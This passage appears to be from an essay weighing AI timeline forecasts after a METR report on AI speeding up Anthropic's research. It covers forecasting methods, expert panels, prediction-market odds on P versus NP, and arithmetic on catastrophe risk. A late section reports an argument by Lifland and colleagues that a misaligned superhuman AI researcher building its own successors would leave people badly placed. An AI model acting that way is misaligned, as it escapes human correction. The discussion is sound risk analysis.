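METR's report on Anthropic was the largest single source of the change. Lifland and colleagues take it to imply that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November. They tried several ways to work out the implications for the first milestone.

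| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report, assuming exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
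| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if better software alone can sustain the feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The full model gives the earliest date partly because it includes AI's help with later research. The date moved later when the runs also had to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

Most of the six methods start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's own figures, so they share the same possible errors, and their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent methods would be. METR was unsure how large the speed-up was and how much of it was due to AI. A forecaster might put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at 70 per cent if METR's estimate is right and 20 per cent if it is badly wrong. With 60 per cent confidence in the estimate, the forecaster's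 overall probability would be 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20, or 50 per cent.

Mathematics contributed less to this update than its timing suggests. The authors had seen the Navier–Stokes proof and OpenAI's October release, and they say that many sources influenced them, but they published ten days before Alpöge announced the Riemann proof. Several of their methods also depend on research taste, the part of AI research least like theorem proving.

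The forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). The article also gives AI speeding up research, rather than proving theorems, as the reason to expect superhuman AI sooner.

### Forecasters who moved less

Even before November, at least one panel had expected slower progress. In spring 2026 LEAP asked when an AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median dates of 2030 for the experts, 2028 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The experts and superforecasters expected AI to reach tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. According to Todd, it reached three hours in April, the month the survey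 began.

Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the average expert on the panel gave a 23 per cent chance to the "rapid" scenario, the one closest to what AI companies' leaders predict, and a 28 per cent chance to a scenario in which AI stays near its 2025 level. The second scenario is now very hard to defend for mathematics and software.

There are better reasons to move forecasts slowly. Mayland compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because companies still have to manufacture things, satisfy regulators and expand from city to city. Mayland was discussing self-driving cars, but the comparison also helps explain why forecasters could be wrong about FrontierMath and right about employment. Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75 per cent in 2030. Todd reports a score of 94 per cent in September 2026,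 although part of the rise probably came from Epoch's corrections to the problems.

The battery argument applies much more to AI's effects on the economy than to AI research, which takes place inside the companies that build the models. These companies can use a better model in their own research the day it finishes training. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect gradual effects on jobs, but a weaker reason to expect a long wait for a superhuman AI researcher.

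Other forecasters have reason to wait until AI succeeds at something less like mathematics before changing their forecasts. The 2025 survey about the speed of AI progress found that experts give far more weight to success at month-long open-ended projects than at day-long tasks. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is a long project, but it isn't open-ended, and a person steered the early part. Some people also changed their forecasts little because they had expected these results and already thought powerful AI would arrive soon.

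### The market on P versus NP

Prediction markets moved much more than most forecasters did. Mowshowitz quotes Patrick McKenzie, a software engineer and writer, who reported in the week of the Riemann proof that the odds on real-money markets of somebody settling P versus NP before 2028 had risen from 5 per cent to more than 50 per cent in a week.

Going from 5 to 50 per cent changes the odds from 1:19 to 1:1, a Bayes factor of 19. Christiano had allowed a factor of 2 for Olympiad gold as evidence about transformative AI. The week's news was more relevant to this question than gold was to that one, because it included the proof that VP ≠ VNP. But 19 is still very large for evidence that includes no new approach to the problem itself.

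Part of the move was probably a correction of a price that had been too low. Mowshowitz calls the reaction excessive but thinks the price should already have been above 5 per cent. If the right figure had been 15 per cent, the news would have had to multiply the odds by only about 6 to raise the probability to 50 per cent. Long-dated markets can stay wrong because correcting them ties up a trader's money for years. A reader of Christiano's post had made this complaint about the Olympiad market.

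The prices for other dates also look wrong. With only 37 days of 2026 left, traders gave a 16 per cent chance of a verified solution before 2027. Mowshowitz thinks this is too high and the prices for 2029 and later are too low. The market is a useful record of how much the week's results surprised people, but a poor guide to when powerful AI will arrive. A proof of P ≠ NP would raise the same question as the Riemann proof did about whether ability in mathematics carries over to other fields.

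### A shorter timeline is not the same as a higher risk

Suppose new evidence raises the estimated chance of powerful AI by 2030 from 25 to 50 per cent, and the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it arrives is 10 per cent. The estimated risk of a catastrophe from AI that arrives by 2030 then doubles, from 2.5 to 5 per cent. But if powerful AI was going to arrive eventually, and would be just as dangerous later, the total risk stays at 10 per cent and is only expected sooner.

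The total risk rises if an early arrival is more dangerous, for instance because safety researchers have had less time. If the risk were 10 per cent for an arrival by 2030 and 5 per cent for a later one, doubling the chance of an early arrival from 25 to 50 per cent would raise the total risk by a fifth, from 6.25 per cent (0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 5) to 7.5 per cent. If Snider is right that AI can do useful safety research before it becomes dangerous, the increase could be smaller or zero.

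Lifland and colleagues think that an early arrival is much more dangerous. They argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. They also think China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. They therefore want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Someone could accept the forecast dates without accepting any of these claims.

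Christiano's other stated update, on hard takeoff, bears more directly on the risk, because a very sudden rise to powerful AI would leave people less time to notice and correct mistakes, whether it began in 2027 or 2040. Going from 30 to 50 per cent raises the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, a factor of about 2.3. Christiano's condition about partial success also applied to this update, so the Olympiad result supports a smaller increase.
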